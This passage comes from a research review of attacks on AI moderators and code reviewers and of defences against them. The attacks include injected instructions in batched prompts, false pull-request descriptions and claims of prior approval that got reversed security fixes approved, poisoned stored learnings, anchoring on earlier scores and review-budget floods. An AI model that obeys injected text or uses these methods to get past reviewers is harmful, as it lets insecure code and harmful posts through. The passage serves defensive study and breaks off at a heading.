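Yue and Yao grouped 200 maths problems and 200 reading questions into batches of five. They had GPT-4o generate malicious instructions, kept 150, and added one to a random question in each batch, making 8,000 test batches in total. Some instructions told the model to add unwanted material, such as a link, to every answer, and others told it to change the answers.

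The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded. In the third column, the operator's prompt included an instruction to treat each question independently. In the last column, the malicious item also contained text meant to cancel that instruction.

| Model | No defence | Told to treat questions independently | Same defence, with an attempt to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
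| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 batches only) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

When the instruction targeted the answers to maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 24.6%. Batches of ten were almost as vulnerable as batches of five. The malicious item's position mattered more than batch size, changing the success rate by up to 27 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Assigning positions at random would therefore prevent the adversary from choosing the most effective one.

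The models were better at recognising offensive content than at recognising interference between items. When the instruction was to produce hate speech, the success rate fell to between 10% and 31% for every model except DeepSeek-R1, where it stayed at 95%.

Yue and Yao also trained a simple classifier to detect attacked batches from the model's internal state after it had read the whole prompt. They tested it on the two smallest models. It was right 94–98% of the time when it had seen the malicious instructions in training, and 92–93% when it hadn't. At that accuracy, it might flag several clean batches in every hundred, which would be tolerable because the operator could process the flagged batches one item at a time and lose only the savings from batching.

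These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Injection has also worked on newer reviewers. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites a demonstration by Guan, Liu and Zhong in which instructions planted in code or in the text of a pull request redirected AI code reviewers, including Claude Code Security Review. The demonstration shows that a reviewer can follow instructions in the material it reads, but it doesn't show that one submission can change the verdict on another.

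### Why a command is different from priming

An injected instruction works because the model treats submitted text as if it came from the operator. Priming requires the adversary to predict whether the model will imitate earlier verdicts or react against them, but an injected instruction avoids this by specifying the outcome.

More capable models also seem to be more vulnerable to injection but less vulnerable to priming. In Yue and Yao's tests, models that answered more questions correctly were usually easier to attack, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Temkit found that larger models were usually less affected by ordinary histories of approvals and rejections.

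Yue and Yao found further evidence inside Llama 3.2 3B, where several attention heads contributed strongly to the attack. Attention heads control which earlier text a model draws on, and these heads attended mostly to the malicious instruction. A batch of harmless posts contains no such instruction.

A defence against commands may therefore do nothing against priming. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to treat questions independently almost eliminated the attack. But the verdicts of Xie and Alanwar's models still depended on the batch when the prompt said that each answer was graded on its own. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differ. A classifier trained to detect injected commands would also have no obvious reason to flag 24 ordinary posts around the gold post.

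### Assurances that the code is safe

In a controlled experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 497 files, of which 247 had a known security flaw and 250 had been repaired. Each model reviewed every file under five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, and the other four suggested, either weakly or strongly, that the file had a flaw or that it was safe.

| Model | Flawed files flagged: neutral | Flawed files flagged: strong assurance | Repaired files flagged: neutral | Repaired files flagged: strong assurance |
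|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The strong assurance almost stopped GPT-4o-mini from flagging anything. Its effect on Opus 4.5's detection of flawed files was much smaller and not statistically significant. The weak assurance lowered detection by less than two percentage points in four of the six models, but by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

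The fall in detection overstates how many real findings some models lost. The researchers checked whether each flag on a flawed file identified the actual flaw. For Opus 4.5, 54.0% of flags did under neutral instructions and 61.5% did under the strong assurance. Multiplying by the detection rates gives roughly 128 and 135 correctly identified flaws, so most of the flags that disappeared had been raised for the wrong reason. Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern, with about 102 and 109 correctly identified flaws. GPT-4o-mini identified only eight of the 247 flaws after the strong assurance.

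A flag raised for the wrong reason can block an adversary's reversed security fix just as well as a flag raised for the right one. The experimenters wrote their assurances into the instructions. An outsider can't do that and has to put any assurance in the submission, where a reviewer may treat it with more suspicion.

### False descriptions and their removal

In isolated tests of two real review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, Alexopoulos and colleagues used misleading descriptions to get approval for 32 of 33 changes that reversed security fixes.

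Blunt claims did not work. The researchers tried eight combinations of standard claims, such as appeals to the author's expertise, on each of the 33 changes. In these 264 tests, the tools approved only one change that they had rejected with a neutral description, and it was rejected in all five repeat reviews. Some claims backfired. Claude Code approved one change with a neutral description but rejected it when the description contradicted the code. In other cases, the reviewer treated a claim of expertise as a sign of deception.

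Removing all of the submitter's text eliminated the measured effect of the false descriptions. When the researchers deleted only the pull request's description, the tools caught 16 of the 32 changes they had previously approved. This helped Claude Code, which caught 12 of 17, more than CodeRabbit, which caught 4 of 15. When the researchers also deleted the commit message and code comments, the tools caught another 12. The remaining four had also passed with neutral descriptions, one because the flaw affected only a set-up that the project advised against, and three because of a bug in CodeRabbit.

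Resubmitting a rejected change rarely got it approved. The researchers took the changes that the tools had rejected when their descriptions were neutral and ran ten more reviews of each. Claude Code approved the change in 7 of 160 reviews and CodeRabbit in 11 of 130. These approvals came from four of the 29 changes, and the other 25 were rejected every time, which fits the threshold model.

Warning the model about the information around the code is less reliable than removing that information. Shahriar and colleagues simulated a review tool and added a warning that this information might come from the submitter. With the warning, the share of detected flaws that misleading information could hide fell from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

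### Replication with more descriptions

SEVRA-Bench tests whether the effect of false descriptions holds across more models and more kinds of claim. Melo and colleagues reversed 150 real security fixes and gave each reversal 15 deceptive descriptions, which made 2,250 code changes. They kept the 1,062 that at least one of two small models had approved, then had eight AI reviewers approve or reject them. The researchers asked for an ordinary review and did not mention security.

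Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 rejected about 70% or more of the changes under every kind of description. The other five reviewers did much worse. False claims that someone had already approved the change were among the most effective, and weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 40% of the changes accompanied by such claims. Claims that the reviewer could check against the code, such as that the change left behaviour untouched, were usually less effective.

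The same code could pass or fail depending on its description. GLM-5 did worst when the description falsely claimed prior approval. When such a claim led it to approve a change, it rejected the identical code under other descriptions more than 80% of the time, so it evidently could find a reason to reject most of these changes.

These rejection rates are lower than they would be on an unfiltered sample, because the researchers discarded the changes that both small models had caught. The filter especially biases the results against those two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, which were also among the eight tested. All 15 descriptions were deceptive, so the benchmark shows which ones worked best but not how much better any of them worked than a neutral description.

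A false claim of prior approval gives the reviewer a specific reason to approve the change, unlike a run of real approvals of unrelated changes, though its effect may look like the assimilation that such a run could cause. The operator can also defeat the false claim by checking whether the approval exists. That check would not stop a primed queue, because the approvals in it would be genuine.

### False assurances, false alarms and null results

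Liu and Gao compared false statements that code was safe with false statements that it was unsafe. They wrote a program that lists risky operations in a C or C++ function and the checks that protect them. They gave models true or false notes about an operation. The false notes were either assurances that a missing check was present or alarms that a check was missing from a repaired function. The whole study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

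False assurances lowered the share of flawed functions that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected, from 75% with true notes to 64%. In a replication on seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. They raised deepseek-chat's rate of correctly clearing repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

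Several results were null or failed to replicate. True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which was not significant. On a fresh sample, deepseek-chat's loss of accuracy from false assurances shrank to 6 points and was no longer significant, while qwen-plus, which had seemed immune, lost 11 points. One rewording of the notes raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first sample. On new functions, it raised accuracy only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. An operator who tries many prompts on one set of examples and keeps the best could easily overestimate how well that prompt protects against false assurances.

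Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. Liu and Gao showed deepseek-chat which claims the code contradicted, and its detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on 300 unseen pairs, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant.

Studies of code comments also disagree. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Thornton, 2026) found that comments arguing for the code's safety had no significant overall effect on eight models, although they caused 28 individual misses. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that comments consistently misled all four flaw detectors it tested. Its comments were tailored to the code and claimed protections elsewhere that the detector couldn't verify, which may explain the stronger effect. The most resistant detector had been trained to reason from the visible code.

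### Willingness to flag or ability to judge

Context could lower detection by making a reviewer less willing to flag anything, which shifts its cut-off and reduces flags on flawed and sound code alike. It could also make the reviewer worse at telling the two apart, which brings their scores closer together.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that context changes a model's willingness to flag code rather than its ability to recognize flaws. They gave eight models 435 pairs of flawed and repaired C and C++ functions, changing the stated author, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier check. Whenever a change raised the share of flawed functions that a model flagged, the share of repaired functions it flagged rose by almost exactly the same amount. The slope relating the two shares was 0.994, where 1 means they moved equally.

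This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models could barely detect flaws to begin with. Half of all the functions were flawed, and only 49–55% of the ones the models flagged were flawed, which is close to guessing. If a model can't tell flawed code from sound code, any influence will move both rates together.

In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 are more informative because it had some ability to distinguish flawed files from repaired ones. It flagged flawed files 7.7 percentage points more often than repaired ones under neutral instructions, and 17.6 points more often after the strong assurance. The wider gap does not necessarily show better discrimination, because the model flagged nearly everything under neutral instructions, which left little room for a difference.

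The threshold model can correct for this. Assuming the scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, the average scores of flawed and repaired files were about 0.5 standard deviations apart under neutral instructions and 0.7 after the assurance. The cut-off moved by a little over half a standard deviation. For GPT-4o-mini, the groups were almost indistinguishable in both conditions, and the cut-off moved by nearly four standard deviations. Both results fit a change in willingness and show no sign of lost ability.

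A change in willingness to answer "vulnerable" doesn't by itself explain Liu and Gao's results. If false notes only moved the cut-off, false alarms should have pushed verdicts towards "vulnerable" about as much as false assurances pushed them towards "safe". In the seven-model replication, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points on average, but false alarms also moved them away from "vulnerable", by 6 points.

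This asymmetry could arise because an alarm prompts the model to search for the missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to look elsewhere. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could usually detect the falsehood but often didn't look for it during an ordinary review. Some of the asymmetry may remain even when it does look, because finding a check is easier than establishing that none exists.

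Neighbouring posts contain no claims about the gold post that a model could check, so they may act more like a general cue than a false note. If they merely make the reviewer less likely to flag posts, this would help only borderline ones, unless the shift were as large as GPT-4o-mini's. A long submission that draws attention away from the reversed security fix could have a larger effect, because the reviewer might miss a flaw it would otherwise easily recognise.

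Even a general cue can have the opposite of the effect an adversary wants. Shahriar and colleagues told models that an earlier check had found the code either vulnerable or safe. Most models flagged more of the flawed functions when told the code was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 28 percentage points higher, but GPT-5.2's was 9 points lower. An adversary who didn't know which model was reviewing the queue couldn't predict whether such a cue would make it flag more or fewer flaws.

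## What is known about deployed review systems

Whether any of these effects could matter in practice depends on what a product puts in the reviewer's context. For code review, the providers document much of what that context includes.

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Copilot, Anthropic's *Code Review* and CodeRabbit all start a separate review for each pull request.

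| Product and date of documentation | What starts a review | What the reviewer can read besides the change | What the verdict does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, October 2026 | A request, or the opening of a pull request if the owner has set this up | The whole repository, its instruction files, stored facts and connected systems such as issue trackers | Advises, unless the owner lets it count as a required approval |
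| Anthropic Code Review, August 2026 | The opening of a pull request, every push of new code, or a comment, depending on the settings | The whole codebase and its instruction files | Advises, and never blocks a merge |
| CodeRabbit, October to December 2026 | The opening of a pull request and, by default, later pushes | Stored preferences, coding guidelines, linked issues, past pull requests and web pages | Advises, unless the owner turns on automatic approval |

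None of the three providers describes putting several people's pull requests into one prompt, so the experiments on batches and running conversations don't apply directly to these products. An adversary would have to use the material in the third column, some of which can come from earlier submissions.

A submitter can also affect the reviewer's context through the change under review. As of October 2026, Copilot reads its instruction files from the branch with the proposed changes, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Unless GitHub treats outside contributions differently, a submitter could rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same change it is reviewing. Dilution within a single change may also have become easier, because Copilot used to skip pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines and GitHub (2026) removed that limit on August 27.

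The products differ in how they handle repeat reviews of the same change. GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat comments that a developer has already resolved or downvoted. CodeRabbit can review only the new commits, so a mistaken verdict on earlier commits may stand.

### What moderation guides recommend

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's moderation guide recommends batching, and its sample code numbers messages in the order of the input list without shuffling them. If an operator supplied posts in order of arrival, the time of posting would determine a post's position in the batch and the posts around it.

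The sample prompt asks the model to list only the violations. Ghorbanpour and Fraser used a similar format in the experiments where adding harmless sentences made models miss more harmful ones. The sample also gives the forbidden categories only by name. The gold post is approved under a single-message prompt that does the same, so an operator who copied the batch example might approve the post even without an attack.

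Anthropic also lists moderation as a use for its batch service, which keeps requests separate. A platform that says it moderates "in batches" could therefore mean that it puts several items in one request or that it submits many separate requests together.

### Stored preferences and facts

CodeRabbit stores the preferences it picks up from comments as short statements called "learnings" and adds the relevant ones to later reviews. In the October 2026 default settings, people outside the organisation can chat with CodeRabbit, and new learnings need no approval. Administrators can restrict chat to members. They can also require approval, but a learning still takes effect after the chosen delay of up to 30 days unless someone rejects it.

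As of December 2026, the hosted version of CodeRabbit also confines a learning from an open pull request to that pull request until somebody merges it. A learning from an outsider's rejected pull request therefore doesn't carry over to other reviews, but one from a harmless pull request that the maintainers merge might. CodeRabbit doesn't describe the same restriction for comments on issues. A stored preference is more like an instruction than priming, because it specifies what the reviewer should do, and an administrator can read and delete it.

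GitHub's equivalent, Copilot Memory, stores facts about a repository along with references to the code that supports them. In March 2026, GitHub announced that it was on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ plans (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*). Only people with write access can trigger the creation of these facts, but the content may come from someone else. According to GitHub's June 2026 documentation, Copilot can store facts from pull requests that were never merged. If a maintainer asked Copilot to review an outsider's change, the outsider's code might become the source of a fact.

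Such a fact should rarely survive, because Copilot applies it only if the current code still supports it, and deletes it after 28 days without use. In January 2026, GitHub reported that its engineers had tested this check by planting facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines, and that the agents caught the problem in every case. GitHub doesn't give the number of cases or report a test of facts that are accurate but misleading. For the reversed security fix, a true note that another file also checks permissions would pass verification and might make the deleted check look redundant.

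### Precedents and feedback

Some AI reviewers look up how people handled similar code before. Atlassian's reviewer retrieves a past change only if it comes from the same repository and exceeds a set level of similarity. In a live experiment in March 2026, developers acted on 41.9% of its comments when it had both the code and the discussion from a similar change, compared with 31.9% in the control group. The experiment covered 15,616 reviews, but only 875 had both kinds of context. The group sizes suggest that the control group included changes without a close precedent, so part of the gap may reflect differences between changes that have precedents and those that don't. An outsider would need an earlier pull request linked to an issue in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, to get content into this context.

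Qodo, another code review product, has a feature that comes closest to letting past decisions set the standard. The feature, described in *Understanding PR history indexing* and in beta as of October 2026, compares each new finding with similar ones in past pull requests. It rates the finding as highly relevant if the team usually fixed such problems and as having low relevance if the team usually ignored them, so assimilation to past decisions is part of the design.

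Qodo's index grows as pull requests merge, so a maintainer has to accept an outsider's change before it can affect ratings. Someone who got many changes merged despite the same warning might lower the rating that warning receives on a later malicious change. But Qodo would still show the warning, with links to the pull requests behind the rating, so a maintainer could notice that they all came from one person.

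CodeRabbit can draw on past pull requests. For a public repository, it uses only that repository's history by default, but for a private one it can use the whole organisation's. CodeRabbit doesn't specify whether this history includes rejected pull requests.

Feedback can also change the reviewer. After a merge, Anthropic counts the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to comments and uses them to tune its reviewer. Since August 2026, Copilot users can mark a comment as addressed, incorrect or not worth fixing, and GitHub passes these reasons to its product team. Atlassian trained a classifier on whether developers had acted on past comments, to predict whether they will act on new ones.

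An outsider who can react to comments could add to this kind of data, but one person's votes probably have little effect among those of all customers. The risk would be greater if an operator automatically adjusted a cut-off using recent traffic from a single queue, since a flood of submissions could then make up much of the data. None of these three companies describes doing that.

### Earlier scores left in the context

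Showing reviewers a stored verdict tests more directly whether carried-over information matters. In an August 2026 anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a failing score from an earlier round usually lowered the new one. The pass mark was 4. The researchers tested a full note, which gave an attempt number and the earlier score, and a shorter note that only called the text a revision. They used 20 texts, five for each of four tasks, and collected 185,271 usable scores from eight models.

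| Model | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | Change in share of passes, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The table compares the full note with no note. The last two changes in the share of passes could be due to chance. The estimate for Claude is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied widely between texts.

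It is unclear how much the previous score itself mattered. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without a note, 4.80 when told the text was a revision, and 4.36 with the full note. The probabilities it assigned to each score hardly depended on whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27. The full note also added the attempt number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the other details.

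The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules, a task closer to moderation. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219, the researchers showed it a wrong label chosen at random, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without one.

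A warning to disregard the earlier result worked on one task and failed on another. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label. On the summary, the note lowered the score by 0.43 without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

These results matter most when a system carries a verdict from one version of an item to the next. A scammer could get an innocent post approved and then edit it into the gold post. If the moderator's prompt still included the old label, that label might help the edited post pass. GitHub limits a similar risk in code review by dismissing Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits. The effect was weakest on code review, and the researchers didn't test verdicts on other people's items.

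### Floods and workload

Unwanted submissions have become common enough for providers to build tools against them. Alongside *Improvements on the pull request overview in public preview*, GitHub announced that maintainers are seeing more low-quality contributions and can now count drafts towards their pull request limits. As of October 2026, CodeRabbit looks for spam and low-quality pull requests by default and adds a warning to its review. Both measures address the time people lose to such submissions. They are not evidence that a flood of submissions has changed an AI reviewer's verdict on other submissions.

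A flood of pull requests could also use up an AI reviewer's budget. Anthropic put the average cost of a review at $15–25 in August 2026, so reviewing a hundred pull requests would cost $1,500–2,500. Once an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, the service skips further reviews, and a missing review doesn't block a merge. CodeRabbit's status check likewise doesn't fail when the service skips a review because of a rate limit. Copilot's automatic reviews use the submitter's allowance by default, which makes it harder to drain someone else's. A maintainer can guard against this by requiring human approval whenever the AI review didn't run.

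To show that a real flood had primed a reviewer, an operator would need to take the borderline items from that period, review each one again in isolation with the same model, and compare the verdicts. Repeating the isolated reviews would show how much of the difference was random. A rise in approvals during the flood wouldn't be enough evidence, because skipped reviews or tired maintainers could also cause it.

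### What the documentation leaves out

The providers' guides describe what a customer could build, which may differ from what a large platform runs. They don't cover how many posts a platform puts in a prompt, whether it fills prompts by arrival time or at random, or whether it sorts posts by topic or suspected harm first. An outsider can see that a post has disappeared but not which other posts were in the same prompt. Without that information, outsiders can't calculate how much of a target post's context an adversary could supply.

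Code review products are better documented, but important details are missing. GitHub says Copilot uses a "carefully tuned mix of models, prompts, and system behaviors", but it hasn't published the mix. A researcher could submit identical changes to two private repositories with different histories and compare the reviews. This would measure the effect of whatever the product carries over from that history, even if its prompts remain secret. The same test is harder on a social platform, where a researcher can't create a second copy of the queue.

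## Tests of isolation, shuffling and other defences

Isolating each item in its own context blocks this kind of manipulation, whether or not the operator knows anyone is attempting it. Defences that use less compute keep several items in one context and are meant to limit how much the items affect each other.

### What isolation guarantees

With one item per prompt, verdicts are separable by construction, as Xie and Alanwar put it. The model never receives the neighbouring items, so an operator doesn't need an experiment to show that they have no influence. This guarantee holds for any model or task, however skilled the adversary is.

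An attention mask, which stops a model from drawing on chosen tokens, can give the same guarantee inside a shared prompt. To isolate an item, the mask must stop both the item's text and its verdict from attending to the other items. In three of the five masking methods that Xie and Alanwar list, the items can't attend to one another, but the model's later output attends to all of them, so other items can still affect each verdict. The item's label and position number must also stay the same in every slot, or the verdict could change when the item moves.

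When Frohmann and colleagues added a mask to their existing document scorer to remove order effects, both its ranking quality and its stability got worse. A mask also requires control over how the model runs, which customers of a hosted model usually lack, but they can send one item per prompt instead.

### What isolation leaves open

An operator who sends one item per prompt still has to leave out stored notes, precedents and scores, or include only those a trusted person has approved.

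Isolation also does not protect against a submitter's misleading description of the item itself. Claude Code and CodeRabbit reviewed each reversed security fix separately, but misleading descriptions still got most of them approved until the researchers removed the submitter's text.

Decisions also changed in 3.1–8.3% of cases when Xie and Alanwar reworded the operator's instruction for judging comments and school answers one at a time. An outsider can't exploit this directly, but it shows that verdicts near the cut-off are still partly arbitrary even when each item is judged alone.

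The server has a smaller influence because it processes many requests on one chip at the same time. The number of other requests can change the order in which the chip adds values, even though those requests aren't part of the model's input. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different totals. When two answers are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks.

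In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when the same prompt was run in a server batch of up to 32 instead of alone. In three small models, automated scoring found changes in 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts. When Kadadekar checked 63 flagged cases by hand, only 17 were real changes, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%, but those figures come from automated scoring alone and may be too high.

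An adversary could affect the server's load by sending many requests, but would have trouble predicting the result. In the 15-model study, 159 answers went from complying to refusing and 81 went the other way. Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the neighbouring requests matters and found no overall effect. That test could detect only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and the server was confirmed to have processed the requests together in just 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 answers that changed direction, 28 moved towards complying, so a small effect remains possible.

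Operators who run their own servers can remove most of this variation with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that give the same result whatever the load. On 55 cases that had looked sensitive, 22 labels changed with the standard software and none changed with the invariant version. Kadadekar tested this on one server set-up with three small models, and measured refusals instead of review verdicts. The highest rate in the study is far below the 11–22% of harm and grading decisions that changed when items shared a prompt.

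### The cost of one item per prompt

Many providers charge less for text that repeats across requests, which reduces the cost of sending the full policy with every item. They store and reuse the results of processing the shared opening of the prompt, called the prefix. Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the input cost per item, where S is the number of shared tokens, L is the number of tokens in an item, k is the number of items in a batch, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The table gives an example with S = 2,000, L = 100, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

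| Arrangement | Formula | Cost per item, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | S + L | 2,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached prefix | cS + L | 300 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | S/k + L | 180 |
| Batch of 25, cached prefix | cS/k + L | 108 |

Isolation without a cache costs almost twelve times as much as an uncached batch. Caching reduces this to 1.7 times the cost of an uncached batch, or 2.8 times the cost of a cached batch.

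Isolation with a cache is cheaper than an uncached batch of k items whenever c, the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price, is below 1/k. If cached tokens are a tenth of the full price, isolation is cheaper for any batch of fewer than ten items. With five items per batch, the uncached batch costs the equivalent of 500 full-price tokens per item, and isolation still costs 300.

The cost gap between isolation and batching depends heavily on item length. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words, or roughly 4,000 tokens, and the gold post is about 25 tokens. Isolation would cost 425 tokens per post, about ten times the 41 in a cached batch. For a code change of 5,000 tokens with 2,000 shared tokens, isolation would cost 5,200 tokens and batching 5,008, a difference of 4%. Platforms that moderate short posts therefore have the strongest reason to batch, while code review has little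 to gain from it.

These savings require all the shared text to come before the item, which is not how Xie and Alanwar arranged their own prompts. They report that Anthropic and OpenAI cache only prefixes above a minimum of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so a 2,000-token prefix wouldn't always qualify. The formulas also omit output tokens and the one-time charge for storing the prefix. An operator that runs its own model can reuse prefixes of any length at almost no cost, so isolation costs about as much as a cached batch.

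Isolation can also slow review and remove useful context. Frohmann and colleagues cut the response time per query by 45% by putting 20 documents in each prompt. A model trained to score one document at a time ranked ordinary search passages about as well as the batched version, but on questions that require combining several documents, sharing a prompt raised the ranking score by 0.043 on a 0-to-1 scale. A reviewer that sees posts one at a time might similarly miss a spam campaign, since 24 near-identical posts are obvious side by side but may look harmless individually. An operator can search for such campaigns with a separate tool and treat a match as its own ground for removal, which keeps the other posts out of the reviewer's context.

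Temkit suggests a compromise in which the operator isolates only the items the model is uncertain about. But the operator can only find out whether the model is uncertain about an item alone by reviewing it alone, so this check would not avoid any isolated reviews. Confidence measured inside a batch may itself be an effect of the batch. The rule would also protect only some of the exposed items, because confident verdicts change with the batch too. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, new batches changed 14–38% of the decisions that models were unsure about when reviewing the item alone. The share of unsure items ranged from 2.4% to 47.8%, so the number of isolated reviews avoided would depend on the model and the task.

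### Shuffling and the adversary's share of the queue

An operator who keeps several items in one context can draw them from the queue at random. This removes any advantage an adversary gets from timing their submissions, though they can still gain one by submitting a larger share of the queue.

Suppose 50 earlier items are in the context and the adversary submitted a share q of a large queue. The chance that at least five of the 50 are theirs is

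P = 1 − Σ C(50, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)⁵⁰⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to 4.

| Adversary's share of the queue | Average number among 50 items | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 10% |
| 10% | 5 | 57% |
| 20% | 10 | 98% |

According to Temkit, five biased turns are enough, in any position. If so, shuffling would do little against someone who controls a tenth of the queue. But that experiment didn't isolate the effect of the five turns, so the table gives the chance of placing five items, not of changing a verdict.

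The value of shuffling depends on how many of the 50 items an adversary needs to control, which is unknown. If one were enough, an adversary with 2% of the queue would get at least one in 64% of the time. If 25 were needed, an adversary with 10% of the queue would almost never succeed.

The size of the shuffled pool matters as much as the randomness of the shuffle. If a platform receives 1,000 posts an hour and an adversary adds 500 in one hour, shuffling each hour's posts separately means a third of that hour's pool comes from the adversary. Shuffling a whole day's posts together reduces the share to about 2%, but some posts then wait a day for a verdict.

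Shuffling replaces an order that the adversary might choose with a random one, but it doesn't make verdicts more stable, because the order of the neighbours causes most of the flips between random batches. A scammer who reposts the gold post also gets a new random order each time. Keeping a fixed order doesn't solve the problem either. As Frohmann and colleagues point out, it just selects one of the many order-dependent results.

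Spreading similar items across different prompts also did little to reduce the effect of order when Frohmann and colleagues tried it with search results. They put documents with neighbouring ranks in separate prompts. Ranking quality rose from 0.370 to 0.422, but the overlap between the sets of documents kept under two different orders rose only from 0.439 to 0.443.

### Limits per submitter

Shuffling works better when the operator also limits how many items each account can submit. Shuffling spreads an adversary's items across the queue, and the limit keeps those items a small share of it.

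In a queue of 10,000 items a day with a limit of five per account, an adversary would need 200 accounts to supply 10% of the queue and 40 to supply 2%. Without shuffling, the limit is weak because five accounts are enough to submit the gold post and 24 neighbours within a few seconds, and a scheduler that fills batches by arrival time might put them all in one prompt. If the whole day's queue were shuffled, the gold post would have an average of 0.06 of those neighbours in its batch.

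An operator could also allow only one item per account in any prompt. The adversary would then need 24 other accounts to surround the gold post, even if the operator didn't shuffle.

Submission limits fail against people who can easily create many accounts, unless the operator recognises linked accounts or gives new ones a lower allowance. They also hinder legitimate heavy users, such as a bot that opens dozens of pull requests to update a project's libraries. The case for limits as a defence against priming rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

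### A test of sorted and balanced orders

Temkit recommends shuffling each batch and balancing it between items that should pass and items that should fail. The evidence comes from an experiment in which three small models each judged 21 items in one conversation, with their earlier answers in the context. In the sorted order, seven clearly good items came first, then seven ambiguous ones, then seven clearly bad ones. In the balanced order, good and bad items alternated. Each model judged each order ten times for each of three subjects (code, comments and meals), for 3,780 calls in total.

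In the sorted order, the share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 at position 14, counting from zero. Temkit describes this as bias building up from the model's own answers, but the clearly bad items also begin at position 14, so a reviewer that judged each item separately and perfectly would also have gone from "yes" to "no". The paper acknowledges that the design can't separate the two explanations.

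The lack of drift in the balanced order has the same weakness as evidence. When good and bad items alternate, the share of "no" answers should not rise with position, whether or not earlier answers influence later ones.

It is more informative to compare each answer in the conversation with the model's answer to the same item alone. On that measure, balancing did worse. The average score was −0.015 in the sorted order, which could be chance, and −0.116 in the balanced order, which was clearly different from zero. Shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the sorted order, so this doesn't prove that sorting is safer, but the experiment doesn't support balancing as a defence. As in the main experiment, the sign of the scores is ambiguous, so it's unclear whether the models became stricter or more lenient.

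To test the effect of order properly, an experimenter would rotate the items so that each appears early in some conversations and late in others, then compare each item's verdicts across positions.

Balancing would also be awkward in practice, because the operator has to predict which items will fail before the reviewer judges them, and the gold post is one of the hardest to predict. A queue where 2.7% of posts are unsafe also has too few bad posts to balance the good ones.

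### Voting

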